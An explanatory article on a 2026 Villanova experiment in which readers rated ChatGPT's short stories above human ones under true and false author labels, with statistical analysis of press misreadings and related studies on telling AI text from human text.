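# Do readers prefer ChatGPT's short stories? The 2026 Villanova experiment on AI fiction and author labels

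## What is this experiment, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, in Pennsylvania, ran an experiment on how people respond to fiction written by artificial intelligence. The journal *Judgment and Decision Making* published it in August 2026. Readers rated short stories by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, higher than short stories by people. They also rated a story higher when the researchers told them that a person had written it, whether or not that was true.

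Much of the press combined these two findings into a single claim that readers like AI fiction until they learn that AI wrote it. Whether the experiment supports this claim depends on who read which stories and what the researchers told them.

### Authors and publication

Sears and Weisberg called their paper *Bot or not*, with a subtitle about whether people can tell human stories from AI ones. Weisberg, a psychologist, is the senior author. The paper first appeared on PsyArXiv, an open psychology archive, as a preprint (a manuscript posted online before journal publication). A third version was public by February 2026. The journal article followed in August, and the journal's publisher, Cambridge University Press, promoted it with a press statement.

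Coverage began on 4 August with Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026). A day later, Mehrotra (2026) wrote in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, on the technology site Digital Trends, that readers often preferred the AI versions, "at least until they learned who actually wrote them". On 6 August the Russian site iXBT made much the same claim in the headline of Darth Sahara's (2026) article *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, saying that ChatGPT had beaten people at short stories, but only while readers did not know the author. A report by the German news agency dpa, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, instead focused mainly on whether readers could identify AI-written stories, as does the paper's subtitle.

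The first study has 1,498 people in the preprint's third version and 1,682 in the published article. The extra 184 could come from further recruitment or from a looser rule about whose answers to discard. The preprint dates from February 2026, so the stories came from a version of ChatGPT that existed by then. Newer models have come out since, which limits what the experiment can show about the technology.

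### The three studies

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* gives the fullest plain account of the design. In Study 1, each of the 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was either a human or an AI, which was false for some readers. The readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

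Ruth, a hypothetical participant, receives a ChatGPT story about a man who returns a library book forty years late. The researchers tell her that a person wrote it. She reads and rates it, but doesn't see the other five stories or rate this one again under a different description.

In Studies 2 and 3, a total of 905 new participants did a different task. Each read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and guessed which was which.

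Some summaries mix these designs up. Holloway, in *News Summary*, a column for self-publishing authors, describes the readers of the large study as guessing who wrote their story, a task given to the 905. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes all 1,682 people as reading six stories each. The second mistake matters more because someone who has read six stories can compare them and pick a favourite, but Ruth has read only one. When headlines say readers "prefer" ChatGPT, they mean that separate groups of people gave different average ratings, since nobody in Study 1 chose an AI story over a human one.

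The experiment also compares human and AI writing using only three stories of each. An even split would put about 140 readers on each pairing of story and description, which is plenty for a stable average. Adding readers would make the results for these six stories more precise, but it wouldn't make the stories more typical of fiction in general.

All the participants came from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. A researcher posts a task with its expected length and fee. Registered adults choose from the tasks they qualify for and complete them on their own devices, usually at home. This method is quick and reaches well beyond the students who take part in many university experiments. But it does not give a random sample of the public, and it is even less representative of people who buy short stories. Ruth reads to the end because she is paid to, while a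 subscriber to a literary magazine might have stopped after a paragraph.

Researchers have also disputed whether everyone on such a panel is a person. In 2026 Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested, from patterns in response times, that AI bots might already be in one of their own Prolific datasets. A reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, argued that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group accepted that its markers had not established the presence of bots, but it still regards online studies as exposed. Bots would be a problem for the Villanova experiment because software would be rating stories written by software. However, the dispute concerned reaction-time data from another laboratory and gives no particular reason to doubt the Villanova ratings.

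### What ChatGPT does when someone asks for a story

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that predicts what text comes next from the text it is given. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes the wider family of such tools as programs that make new text, images or music by predicting patterns from massive amounts of data.

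Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a short story about a man who returns a library book forty years late. The model splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. When the story so far ends with "He set the book down on the", tokens such as "counter" and "desk" get high probabilities and "volcano" gets a tiny one. The program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A thousand-word story takes more than a thousand of these rounds. Recent versions can write a plan before they start the story, and they produce the plan in the same way.

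The probabilities come from training. Engineers run the model over an enormous amount of existing writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that its predictions fit that writing better. People then compare the model's answers with one another, and the engineers adjust the numbers again to make the kind of answer people preferred more likely.

The model tends to write what usually comes next. But it chooses words partly at random, so the same request gives a different story each time, and after the second stage of training its habits are no longer simply those of the writing it learned from. The technology site Stuff (2024) was therefore close to right but slightly too strong when it said that the algorithms generate the most likely outcome from their data, and that this makes AI stories predictable.

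This process involves no experience of borrowing a book or feeling guilty about one. Scientific American describes the contrast as "patterns in text rather than contact with the world", and many people think fiction is made from that contact. Weisberg, quoted in The Star, thinks the public underestimates AI because people assume that creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience.

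### The terms

The *source* of Ruth's story is who wrote it, a person or ChatGPT. The *label* is what the researchers told her about who wrote it, whether true or false. For Ruth, the source is ChatGPT and the label is human. Study 1 had readers in all four combinations of source and label.

False labels let researchers measure the effect of the writing separately from the effect of the label. If every label were true, every ChatGPT story would carry the AI label, and researchers could not tell whether a low rating was due to the writing or to the reader's opinion of AI.

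The *text effect* is the difference in ratings between AI-written and human-written stories, averaged over the labels. The *label effect* is the difference in ratings between stories labelled human and stories labelled AI, averaged over the sources. An *interaction* means that the size or direction of the text effect depends on the label.

An example with made-up numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose a person has also written a story about an overdue library book. Each reader sees one of the two stories, with one label, and rates it out of ten. Here are two ways the averages could come out.

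| Source | Label | Average rating, case A | Average rating, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Human | 6 | 6 |
| Person | AI | 5 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | Human | 7 | 7 |
| ChatGPT | AI | 6 | 4 |

In case A, the ChatGPT story averages 6.5 across the two labels and the human story averages 5.5, so the text effect is one point in ChatGPT's favour. The label effect is one point in favour of the human label. The AI label lowers the ChatGPT story's score from 7 to 6 and the human story's from 6 to 5. There is no interaction, because ChatGPT's story leads by one point under either label.

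Case B differs in a single cell. ChatGPT's story still scores one point higher under the human label, but it scores one point lower under the AI label, 4 against 5. The effect of the text depends entirely on the label, and its average across the two labels is zero. A real result like this would justify the headline about a preference that disappears, or even reverses, when readers believe an AI is the author.

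In case A, readers rate ChatGPT's text one point higher than the human text whichever label they see. Yet the two honestly labelled stories, the human one labelled human and the ChatGPT one labelled AI, both score 6. When there is no interaction, the gap between honestly labelled stories is the text effect minus the label effect, and in case A these are equal, so they cancel out. The tie therefore doesn't mean that readers responded differently to the writing once they knew who wrote it.

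Other researchers have isolated either the effect of the label or the effect of the text. In each of two experiments, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave all their readers the same human-written text and varied only the stated authorship, so any difference in ratings had to come from the label. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 people two stories by ChatGPT and one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia, with no information about where any of them came from.

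Farrell's readers gave *blind ratings*, meaning that they were told nothing about the author. Study 1 at Villanova had no blind ratings. According to the preprint, half the readers got the human label and half got the AI label, so everyone had some belief about who wrote the story, even if the label was false. A reader who thinks a person wrote a story may well rate it differently from a reader who has been told nothing. No reader in Study 1 judged a story blind, then discovered the author and reconsidered, although phrases like "until they learned" suggest this.

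The readers rated each story's quality and their *absorption*, which is how far they felt drawn into it. Absorption is closely related to what other researchers call narrative transportation. A researcher quoted by Live Science compared it to being so engrossed in a film at the cinema that "you don't feel the sticky seats". The two ratings can differ. Ruth might think her library story well made but keep noticing the clock, or she might be gripped by it and later decide it was rather poor.

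The last term, *chance level*, is used in the guessing studies. It is the share of correct answers that pure guessing would produce, and it depends on the task. If a reader knows that exactly one of two stories is by a person, guessing will be right half the time, so the chance level is 50 percent. If the reader has to judge each story separately, without knowing how many are by people, guessing will get both right only 25 percent of the time. A score of 40 percent would therefore be poor in the first task and fairly good in the second.

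## How did the 1,682 readers rate the stories, and did the label reverse their preference?

Readers rated ChatGPT's stories about 6 percent higher for quality than the stories by people, and about 8 percent higher for absorption. Labelling a story as human-written raised its ratings by roughly 3 percent. These percentages, which come from the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, imply that ChatGPT's stories still scored about 3 percent higher for quality when all the stories were labelled truthfully. That does not fit the claim that readers preferred ChatGPT only until they knew the author.

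That last figure takes some arithmetic, which depends on how the researchers combined the stories with the labels.

### The stories and the labels

The six stories formed three pairs, each with one story by a person and one by ChatGPT on a similar theme. Without this matching, a higher score for ChatGPT might only have meant that readers preferred its subjects. But two stories on a similar theme can still differ in length, vocabulary, plot and ending. If ChatGPT's stories were much shorter, for instance, paid readers might have liked them partly for that reason.

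*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a report in the Beijing News (新京报), says instead that ChatGPT generated its three stories from the three human ones. If so, the human writers deserve some of the credit for ChatGPT's versions, since it would have had to invent the characters and plot itself if given only a theme. ChatGPT more likely worked from themes alone, because the Beijing News was summarising English-language coverage, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions only shared themes.

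The prompts would settle the question, but neither the abstract of *Bot or not* nor the more detailed news reports include them. Those sources also omit the version of ChatGPT and the stories' titles, authors and lengths.

According to 新京报, half the readers were told the truth about the author and half were told the opposite. This fits the preprint's equal numbers of human and AI labels, since an even split satisfies both descriptions.

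| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the story | about 420 readers, true label | about 420 readers, false label |
| ChatGPT wrote the story | about 420 readers, false label | about 420 readers, true label |

Each column and each diagonal holds half the readers. Ruth, who read ChatGPT's library story under the human label, is in the lower-left cell.

An experiment like this assigns each reader to a group at random. One reader may rate generously, and another may dislike everything to do with AI. With 420 people in each group, such differences mostly even out, so a clear gap between two groups' averages probably comes from the stories or the labels. If readers had picked their own stories, more AI enthusiasts might have chosen ChatGPT's and raised their scores.

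If everyone had read all six stories, as Il Foglio mistakenly reported, the experiment would have produced 10,092 ratings instead of 1,682. The researchers could also have compared each reader's scores across stories, which would have removed the difference between generous and harsh raters. The actual design was less precise, but Ruth never saw one story labelled "human" next to another labelled "AI", so she had less chance to work out what the researchers were testing and adjust her answers to suit.

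### What the readers rated

Readers judged the stories' quality and how absorbed they were in them. 新京报 reports that the questions covered attention, immersion, emotional involvement and mental imagery. The newspaper treats these as parts of quality, but they describe absorption. They also match the four parts of the Story World Absorption Scale, a questionnaire that Moniek Kuijpers and colleagues published in 2014, so Sears and Weisberg may have used that scale or a similar one.

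For Ruth, attention would mean losing track of time while she read. Immersion would mean feeling as though she were in the library, and emotional involvement would mean sharing the man's embarrassment as he reached the counter. Imagery would mean being able to picture the counter. A reader can score high on one of these and low on another. Ruth might picture the library clearly but not care what happened to the man, and a single absorption score would average over that difference.

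Online studies commonly exclude people who fail an attention check or finish impossibly fast. Some also exclude people who can't remember the label, which tends to make the label effect larger because people who have forgotten the label are unlikely to respond to it. The abstract and the news reports don't mention which rules Sears and Weisberg applied.

The preprint has 1,498 readers and the article 1,682, and neither explains the difference. It is unlikely to matter much for the main finding, because the additional 184 readers are only 11 percent of the final sample. If the first 1,498 readers had rated ChatGPT's stories 6 percent higher, the other 184 would have had to rate the human stories about 3 percent higher to bring that lead down to 5 percent, and almost 50 percent higher to eliminate it.

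### How large the differences were

The meaning of a 6 percent difference depends on how the researchers numbered the rating scale. If human stories averaged 5.0 and ChatGPT's averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, ChatGPT's lead would be 6 percent. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the averages would be 4.0 and 4.3, and the lead would be 7.5 percent. Il Foglio does not explain which scale its percentages refer to.

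Psychologists therefore usually divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The result is an effect size called Cohen's *d*. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Neither the abstract nor Il Foglio gives the standard deviations, but a similar experiment allows a rough estimate. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers evaluated short fiction under different author labels. The average ratings lay between 4.37 and 4.72 and the standard deviations between 1.28 and 1.54, so a typical spread was about 31 percent of the average. If the Villanova ratings spread out to the same degree, these are the effect sizes:

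- ChatGPT's 6 percent lead in quality is a *d* of about 0.2.
- Its 8 percent lead in absorption is a *d* of about 0.25.
- The 3 percent gain from the human label is a *d* of about 0.1.

With a *d* of 0.2, quality ratings differ far more among individual readers than between the two kinds of story. If one reader of a ChatGPT story and one reader of a human story are picked at random, the reader of the ChatGPT story gives the higher rating about 55 times in 100. For the label, the figure is about 53 in 100. Time's headline that AI is "simply more engaging" may be a fair description of the averages, but it suggests a much bigger gap than most people would notice.

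The averages could also hide large differences between the three pairs of stories. ChatGPT's average lead would be 6 percent if it led by that much in every pair, but also if it led by 18 percent in one pair and tied in the other two. In the second case, the finding would reflect one good ChatGPT story or one weak human one. The abstract and Il Foglio give only the combined result. How well six stories can represent fiction in general is a separate problem.

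### The four groups in one equation

A standard way to analyse a design like this is to write each reader's rating as a sum:

rating = b0 + b1·source + b2·label + b3·(source × label)

Here, source is 1 if ChatGPT wrote the story and 0 if a person did. Label is 1 for the human label and 0 for the AI label. Each real rating also includes that reader's deviation from the group average.

For a human-written story labeled as AI, source and label are both 0, so the group's average is b0. The average is b0 + b1 for a ChatGPT story labeled as AI, and b0 + b2 for a human-written story labeled as human.

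Only Ruth's group, with a ChatGPT story and a human label, has a 1 for both, so its average is b0 + b1 + b2 + b3. The interaction, b3, measures how far that average lies above or below the score predicted from the other three groups.

With this coding, b1 is ChatGPT's lead under the AI label only. The text effect averages that lead over both labels, so the two are equal only when b3 is zero.

If the label changes quality ratings by the same amount for both kinds of story, the reported effects can be illustrated as 6 points for ChatGPT's authorship and 3 points for a human label. If a human-written story with the AI label scores 100, it scores 103 with its true label. ChatGPT's story scores 106 with its true label and 109 with the false one. These scores are illustrative, as the abstract and the press reports don't give the real averages for the four groups.

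Other sets of scores would produce the same two effects. In every column of the next table, ChatGPT's stories score 6 points higher averaged over the labels, and the human label adds 3 points averaged over the sources.

| Source | Label | Effects simply add | Lead shrinks under AI label | Lead vanishes under AI label | Lead reverses under AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | AI | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 |
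| Person | Human | 103 | 102 | 100 | 99 |
| ChatGPT | AI | 106 | 105 | 103 | 102 |
| ChatGPT | Human | 109 | 110 | 112 | 113 |
| Interaction (b3) | | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The last column shows a reversal, like case B in the earlier example. ChatGPT's text wins 113 to 99 under the human label and loses 104 to 102 under the AI label, so b1 is negative and b1 + b3 is positive in the equation.

### Whether the label reversed the preference

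Among readers who were told the true author, ChatGPT's story scored 3 points higher than the person's in all four columns (106 to 103, 105 to 102, 103 to 100, and 102 to 99).

Ch is the average rating for ChatGPT's stories with the human label, and Ca is their average with the AI label. Ph and Pa are the same averages for people's stories.

Text effect = ½(Ch + Ca − Ph − Pa)

Label effect = ½(Ch + Ph − Ca − Pa)

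Text effect − label effect = Ca − Ph

Subtracting the label effect from the text effect cancels out the two groups with false labels and leaves the gap between the truthfully labelled groups, whether or not text and label interact. With a text effect of 6 and a label effect of 3, that gap is 3 points in ChatGPT's favour. If the label's 3 percent also applies to absorption, where ChatGPT led by 8 percent, the gap there is about 5 points.

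Readers who correctly believed they were reading ChatGPT gave higher average ratings than readers who correctly believed they were reading a person. This is the comparison in Study 1 closest to the situation the headlines describe.

The headlines could still be right in a narrower sense if ChatGPT's lead disappeared when both kinds of story carried the AI label. For that to happen, readers would have had to like human writing *more* when they thought a machine had produced it, as the last two columns of the table show. In the column where the lead vanishes, human-written stories score 103 with the false AI label and 100 with their true label. In the column where the lead reverses, they score 104 and 99.

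Among truthfully labelled stories, ChatGPT's led by 3 points. Their lead among stories labelled AI equals those 3 points plus whatever the human label adds to the ratings of human-written stories. That lead would vanish only if the human label lowered those ratings by 3 points. But 新京报 reports that the human label raised ratings whoever had written the story. If that is right, ChatGPT's stories led by more than 3 points among those labelled AI.

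A journalist might have based that sentence on the overall average, without seeing the separate groups. But the size of the sample is also evidence against a reversal. If the ratings were as spread out as those in *Know Your Author*, an estimate of b3 with 420 readers in each group would typically be off by about 3 points. For the lead to vanish, b3 would have to be 12, four times that error. An interaction that large would have stood out in the analysis, and Sears and Weisberg would have had little reason to summarise the study in their abstract as two separate effects.

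A small interaction is harder to rule out. In the column where the lead shrinks, b3 is only 4 points, not much more than the typical error, so an experiment of this size could easily miss it. The AI label may well have hurt ChatGPT's stories somewhat more than the human ones.

Il Foglio's sentence about the additional 3 percent refers to ChatGPT's stories, so the figure may be the label's effect on those stories alone rather than an average over all six.

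In that case, ChatGPT's stories with the AI label would average 1.5 points below ChatGPT's overall average and 4.5 points above the overall average for human-written stories. To match them under the AI label, the human-written stories would have to score 4.5 points above their own average, and therefore 4.5 points below it under the human label. The human label would then lower their ratings by 9 points and raise ChatGPT's by 3, so it would lower ratings on average. Sears and Weisberg found that it raised them, so a reversal is impossible on this reading too.

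### What the headlines claimed

Many of the reports focus on Ruth's group. The Star leads with the top ratings that readers gave to chatbot stories they wrongly took for human work. *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas con IA* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that readers prefer AI stories, especially when they mistakenly believe a person wrote them. Губайловский's *Люди предпочитают рассказы, написанные ИИ*, on the Russian site TechInsider, also uses "especially" for this case.

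These descriptions fit the results, but knowing which group came top isn't enough to tell whether the label changed the preference. Ruth's group comes top in every column of the table above, including the one where the effects add and the one where the lead reverses. If the text and the label each raise ratings, the group with both advantages will come first.

Readers rated the AI texts higher, especially when the researchers wrongly credited them to a person. The summary attached to Darth Sahara's article is correct on this point, but the headline incorrectly uses "only" instead of "especially".

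Every reader in Study 1 saw an author label, but other reports describe readers who knew nothing about the author. *Wpadliśmy w pułapkę. Wolimy historie pisane przez AI niż przez ludzi*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek, reports that adults rate AI stories higher if they don't know who wrote them. 新京报 describes the labels correctly but two paragraphs later attributes ChatGPT's higher scores to blind reading.

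A more generous interpretation is that readers with a false label "did not know" the true author. That group includes Ruth, but it also includes the people who read a human-written story labeled as AI, who gave the lowest ratings of all four groups if the two effects simply add. Believing that the author is human raises a rating, but merely being wrong about the author does not.

Mehrotra's phrase "until they learned" would fit an experiment in which Ruth rated her story twice, before and after learning who wrote it. Her second rating might fall because she thinks less of AI writing or because she resents being tricked, or it might stay the same because she doesn't want to look inconsistent. Giving each reader one label before a single rating avoids these complications, but it cannot show how any reader's opinion changes.

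The Star also mixes up the studies. It reports that nearly 2,000 participants could not tell human stories from AI ones, but only the 905 people in Studies 2 and 3 tried to.

Not all of the coverage went this far. Time's headline contains no reversal. The American public radio programme Marketplace is more cautious still. Its introduction to *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) suggests that people "might be pretty happy with bot-generated prose", which the ratings support.

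### What a group without labels could add

*Know Your Author* included the blind group that Study 1 lacked. The experiment used two stories and had about 250 participants. Some readers saw a human label, some an AI label and some no label. The researchers expected the unlabelled stories to score between those labelled human and those labelled AI.

| Label | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
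| Human | 4.72 | 1.28 |
| AI | 4.52 | 1.54 |
| None | 4.37 | 1.40 |

The unlabelled stories received the lowest ratings, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. If labels made no difference, gaps this large would turn up in more than one in five experiments. The researchers also found no sign that the labels affected ratings of the two stories differently.

This result doesn't contradict the label effect at Villanova, because the experiment behind it was too small to detect an effect of that size. With about 85 readers in each group, two averages must differ by roughly 0.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A 3 percent difference is only about 0.14 points.

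Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about calling the human-labelled readers at Villanova "blind", which assumes that people given no label respond as if a person had written the story. In *Know Your Author*, the average ratings of the unlabelled group and the human-label group were the furthest apart. That gap may also be due to chance, but it doesn't support treating the two groups as the same. Sears and Weisberg would have needed a third group to find out how blind readers would rate the six Villanova stories, and about 840 more people to make it as large as each of the other two.

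## Could readers tell which stories ChatGPT had written?

Readers mostly couldn't tell. In Studies 2 and 3, 905 people each read one story by a person and one by ChatGPT, then guessed which was which. Il Foglio reports that they answered correctly 39 percent of the time in one study and 52 percent in the other. If random guessing gives 50 percent, one group did about as well as chance and the other did worse.

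The Villanova result is about ordinary readers, and people with more practice can do much better. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, frequent users of ChatGPT identified AI-written articles almost perfectly when the researchers pooled their votes.

The guesses also matter for Study 1, because a false label works only if the reader believes it. If Ruth had recognised ChatGPT's style in her library story, she would probably have ignored the label saying a person wrote it. But readers in Studies 2 and 3 were so poor at identifying the author that most people in Study 1 probably had no strong reason to doubt their labels.

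### What counted as a correct guess

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers asked participants which of two stories a person wrote. According to the abstract of *Bot or not*, participants guessed the origin of each story. These tasks are the same if participants knew that exactly one story was written by a person. If they didn't know that, they could have guessed that people wrote both stories, or that ChatGPT wrote both.

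The chance level depends on what Tom knows and how the researchers score his answers. The table assumes that each study had about 450 people, roughly half of the 905.

| Task | What counts as correct | Chance level | Where 39 percent falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom knows that exactly one story is by AI | Picking the right one | 50% | 4.7 standard errors below chance |
| Tom judges each story separately | Getting both right | 25% | 6.9 standard errors above chance |
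| Tom judges each story separately | Each answer scores on its own | 50% | At least 4.7 standard errors below chance |

The standard error is the typical amount by which a result differs from its expected value by chance. For n people who each have a probability p of being right, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.5 and 450 people, it is √(0.25/450), or about 2.4 percentage points.

Guessing would therefore give about 225 correct answers out of 450, and 39 percent is about 176. A gap that large would occur by chance in a few experiments out of a million. A score of 52 percent is less than one standard error above 50, and guessing would give a score at least that far from 50 in about four experiments out of ten.

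Sears and Weisberg appear to have used the 50 percent baseline. Their abstract reports that participants did no better than chance, which couldn't be true if chance were 25 percent, because 39 and 52 percent are both far above that. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also describes the lower score as below chance. An uneven split of the 905 participants between the studies wouldn't change much, because 39 percent would be ordinary chance variation around 50 only if the study with that score had fewer than about 80 participants.

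The 50 percent baseline is right for the lower score only if readers knew that exactly one of the two stories was human, or if each answer was scored separately. If readers could instead answer "both human" and had to label both stories correctly to succeed, a reader who flipped a coin for each story would succeed 25 percent of the time. A reader who assumed there was one of each and guessed which was which would succeed 50 percent of the time. If half the readers used each method, guessing would give 37.5 percent, very close to the actual 39.

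That would make the low score an ordinary result of guessing. It could also explain the 13-point gap between the two studies, which is about four times its standard error, so luck is a poor explanation. If only the higher-scoring study told readers that exactly one story was by AI, that instruction alone could have raised the score. The studies may also have used different stories. Neither the abstract nor the press coverage describes how the studies differed.

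MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes readers as picking out the human author, which supports the simpler reading that chance was 50 percent in both studies. If so, the readers who scored 39 percent were making a systematic mistake.

### How readers could do worse than a coin

A reader who saw no difference between the two stories would be right half the time by guessing. To be wrong 61 percent of the time, a group of readers has to notice something that separates ChatGPT's stories from human ones and take it as a sign of the wrong author. The Star's report that participants were unable to tell the difference is therefore a fair description of the 52 percent accuracy result, but it is doubtful for the 39 percent result.

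Readers may have assumed that a person wrote the story they preferred. In Study 1, readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher. Most people don't expect good fiction from a machine, so a reader who prefers ChatGPT's story will tend to think it is the human one. Readers also did slightly worse than chance in Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's poetry experiment.

If everyone in Studies 2 and 3 credited the story they liked better to a person, they would be right about 45 percent of the time, because ChatGPT's story gets the higher rating about 55 times in 100. The figure could be nearer 42 percent because each person reads both stories, which removes the difference between generous and harsh raters. Even that is slightly above the observed 39 percent, and real readers wouldn't all follow the rule. So preference could explain part of the error, but probably not all of it unless the stories in that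 study divided readers more sharply than the average pair in Study 1.

An older experiment makes the explanation less certain. In *The Pure Poet*, researchers had GPT-2, a much weaker forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, continue first lines from texts and poems by classic authors. In the first study, 120 participants read nine of these continuations and nine written by people. In the second, 302 participants read nine GPT-2 continuations and the nine original passages. For each text, they said whether they thought an AI tool had written it and how sure they were.

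The readers found GPT-2's continuations less well written, less interesting and less inspiring than the human texts. Guessing that a person had written the better text would have worked well, but their accuracy was still generally low. Either they seldom guessed this way, or their opinions of individual texts varied too widely for it to help. They were also overconfident, so their certainty was a poor guide to whether they were right.

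The Villanova score could also have been low because of a misleading story rather than a general tendency among readers. If every reader in a study judged the same pair, and its human story was unusually tidy or bland, most of them might have guessed wrong for that reason alone. The standard error of 2.4 points doesn't account for luck in the choice of stories. Results can vary a lot from story to story. In an online test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence, the voters as a group were right about three stories, wrong about three and undecided on two, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

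### Whether experts did better

Participants who rated their own expertise with AI more highly tended to guess better, but those who rated their expertise in literature more highly did not. Sears and Weisberg suspect that regular users learn to recognize the patterns of AI prose, and 新京报 adds that other readers may too as they read more of it.

Holloway reports that people with high AI expertise did better than chance at telling the stories apart, but the correlation in the abstract doesn't establish that. If, in the lower-scoring study, the half of readers with less AI expertise were right 34 percent of the time and the other half 44 percent, expertise and accuracy would have a positive correlation of about 0.1, even though both halves did worse than chance.

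According to Il Foglio's article, which was translated into English by AI, Weisberg described readers with a literary background as less accurate. That could mean less accurate than the AI experts or than everyone else. The abstract supports only the weaker claim that literary expertise did not correlate positively with correct guesses.

Self-ratings are a loose measure of how much people know about AI or literature. People might call themselves AI experts because they write software, use ChatGPT every day or read a lot of news about it, but only daily use would expose them to much of its prose. A keen reader of thrillers and a professor of modern fiction might rate their knowledge of literature the same. A paid online panel also contains few editors or novelists, so the lack of a correlation is weak evidence of how well they would identify ChatGPT's stories.

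The correlation also doesn't show that learning about AI makes people better judges. Younger readers, for instance, might both use AI more and take more care with online tasks. If the researchers asked about expertise after the guesses, people who had felt sure of their answers might have rated their own expertise higher. Weisberg suggests that better AI literacy could help people cope with a world full of AI text, which is plausible. To test this, researchers would have to give one group practice with AI stories and compare it with a group that had none.

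### The frequent users

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer provide better evidence that experience matters, because they grouped people by how they used AI rather than how expert they felt. They hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, label each one as human or AI, and explain their decisions. People who seldom used language models did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training or feedback, and they remained accurate when the researchers paraphrased the AI text to disguise it.

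A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters if they are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes. If five readers are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 117 articles, or two or three times in 300. The figure of one mistake in 300 is therefore for a panel, and a single member would make more. When voters are usually wrong, the majority is less accurate than they are. Five readers who each have a 39 percent chance of being right would reach the correct verdict only 30 percent of the time.

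The five readers looked for words that AI favours, but also considered how formal, original and clear the writing was. Someone who asks ChatGPT for text every day sees hundreds of examples they know it wrote, which is a kind of unintended training. Devoted novel readers don't get that training, which would explain why AI expertise helped at Villanova and literary expertise didn't.

### Hotel reviews and other kinds of text

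Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) describes a much larger public test led by the forensic linguists Claire Hardaker and Georgina Brown. Visitors to a website read 15 positive hotel reviews and decide whether a person or an AI wrote each one. By 20 July 2026 the site had recorded 7,066 sets of answers, or 105,990 judgements, and 64.8 percent of them were correct.

Choosing between two texts is usually easier than judging one alone, because the reader can compare them. In the standard statistical model, a reader who judges single texts correctly 65 percent of the time should choose correctly between two about 70 percent of the time. If Villanova's readers did choose between two stories, their scores of 39 and 52 percent are even worse relative to those of Lancaster's readers than the difference in percentages shows.

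The participants differed as well as the texts. Anyone can take the Lancaster quiz, and many people found it through a Guardian article about AI and language. Lancaster University's *Text editions* mentions groups who took it as part of their training. Such people probably know more about AI writing than the average Prolific participant. Some people also take the quiz again after seeing their score, which gives them some feedback. Sears and Weisberg's participants read only one pair of stories, so they had no earlier answers to learn from.

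Genre probably also affects how well readers can spot AI writing. A reader of a hotel review can look for details that a real guest would mention, such as a broken lift or the name of the street. This check doesn't work for fiction, because human novelists invent such details too. Even for reviews, the Lancaster team found that the clues people trust are often unreliable. Readers named fluency, blandness and a lack of specific details as signs of AI, but plenty of human reviews have all of these.

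Readers' accuracy with arguments seems to fall somewhere in between. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75 percent.

A longer text should be easier to identify because it contains more evidence. If a reader could judge a single paragraph correctly 55 percent of the time, combining the clues from sixteen equally informative and independent paragraphs would raise that to about 69 percent. The gain is smaller in practice because paragraphs of one story share a style and often repeat the same clue. Length also helps only readers who interpret the clues correctly. A reader who takes polish as proof of a human author will only become more certain after reading more polished pages. Villanova's participants had entire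 stories and did worse than people reading hotel reviews.

### Detection software

Developers train AI detectors on large collections of text whose authors they know, giving the detectors far more examples than any reader could learn from. Frequent AI users learn in a similar way from the responses to their own requests. Detectors can still miss AI text or flag human text. Wrongly flagging human text can damage a writer's career. Marketplace notes that authors have lost publishing deals, or had shops withdraw their books, after being accused of using AI.

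Critics had accused Pangram, a commercial AI detector, of bias against African and Caribbean authors. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports two recent tests of that charge on fiction. The writer Vauhini Vara ran 25 winning stories from the Caine Prize for African Writing through the program, which classified them all as entirely human. The researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty tested 187 books by African authors, published between 2020 and 2026, and Pangram found signs of AI in one.

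Most of the Caine-winning stories are older than ChatGPT, so Pangram's verdicts on them are almost certainly correct. But with only 25 stories, Pangram could wrongly flag as many as one human story in nine and still plausibly judge all 25 correctly. Chakrabarty's larger sample gives a false-positive rate of about half a percent, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. It could also be zero, since the one flagged book may have been written with AI.

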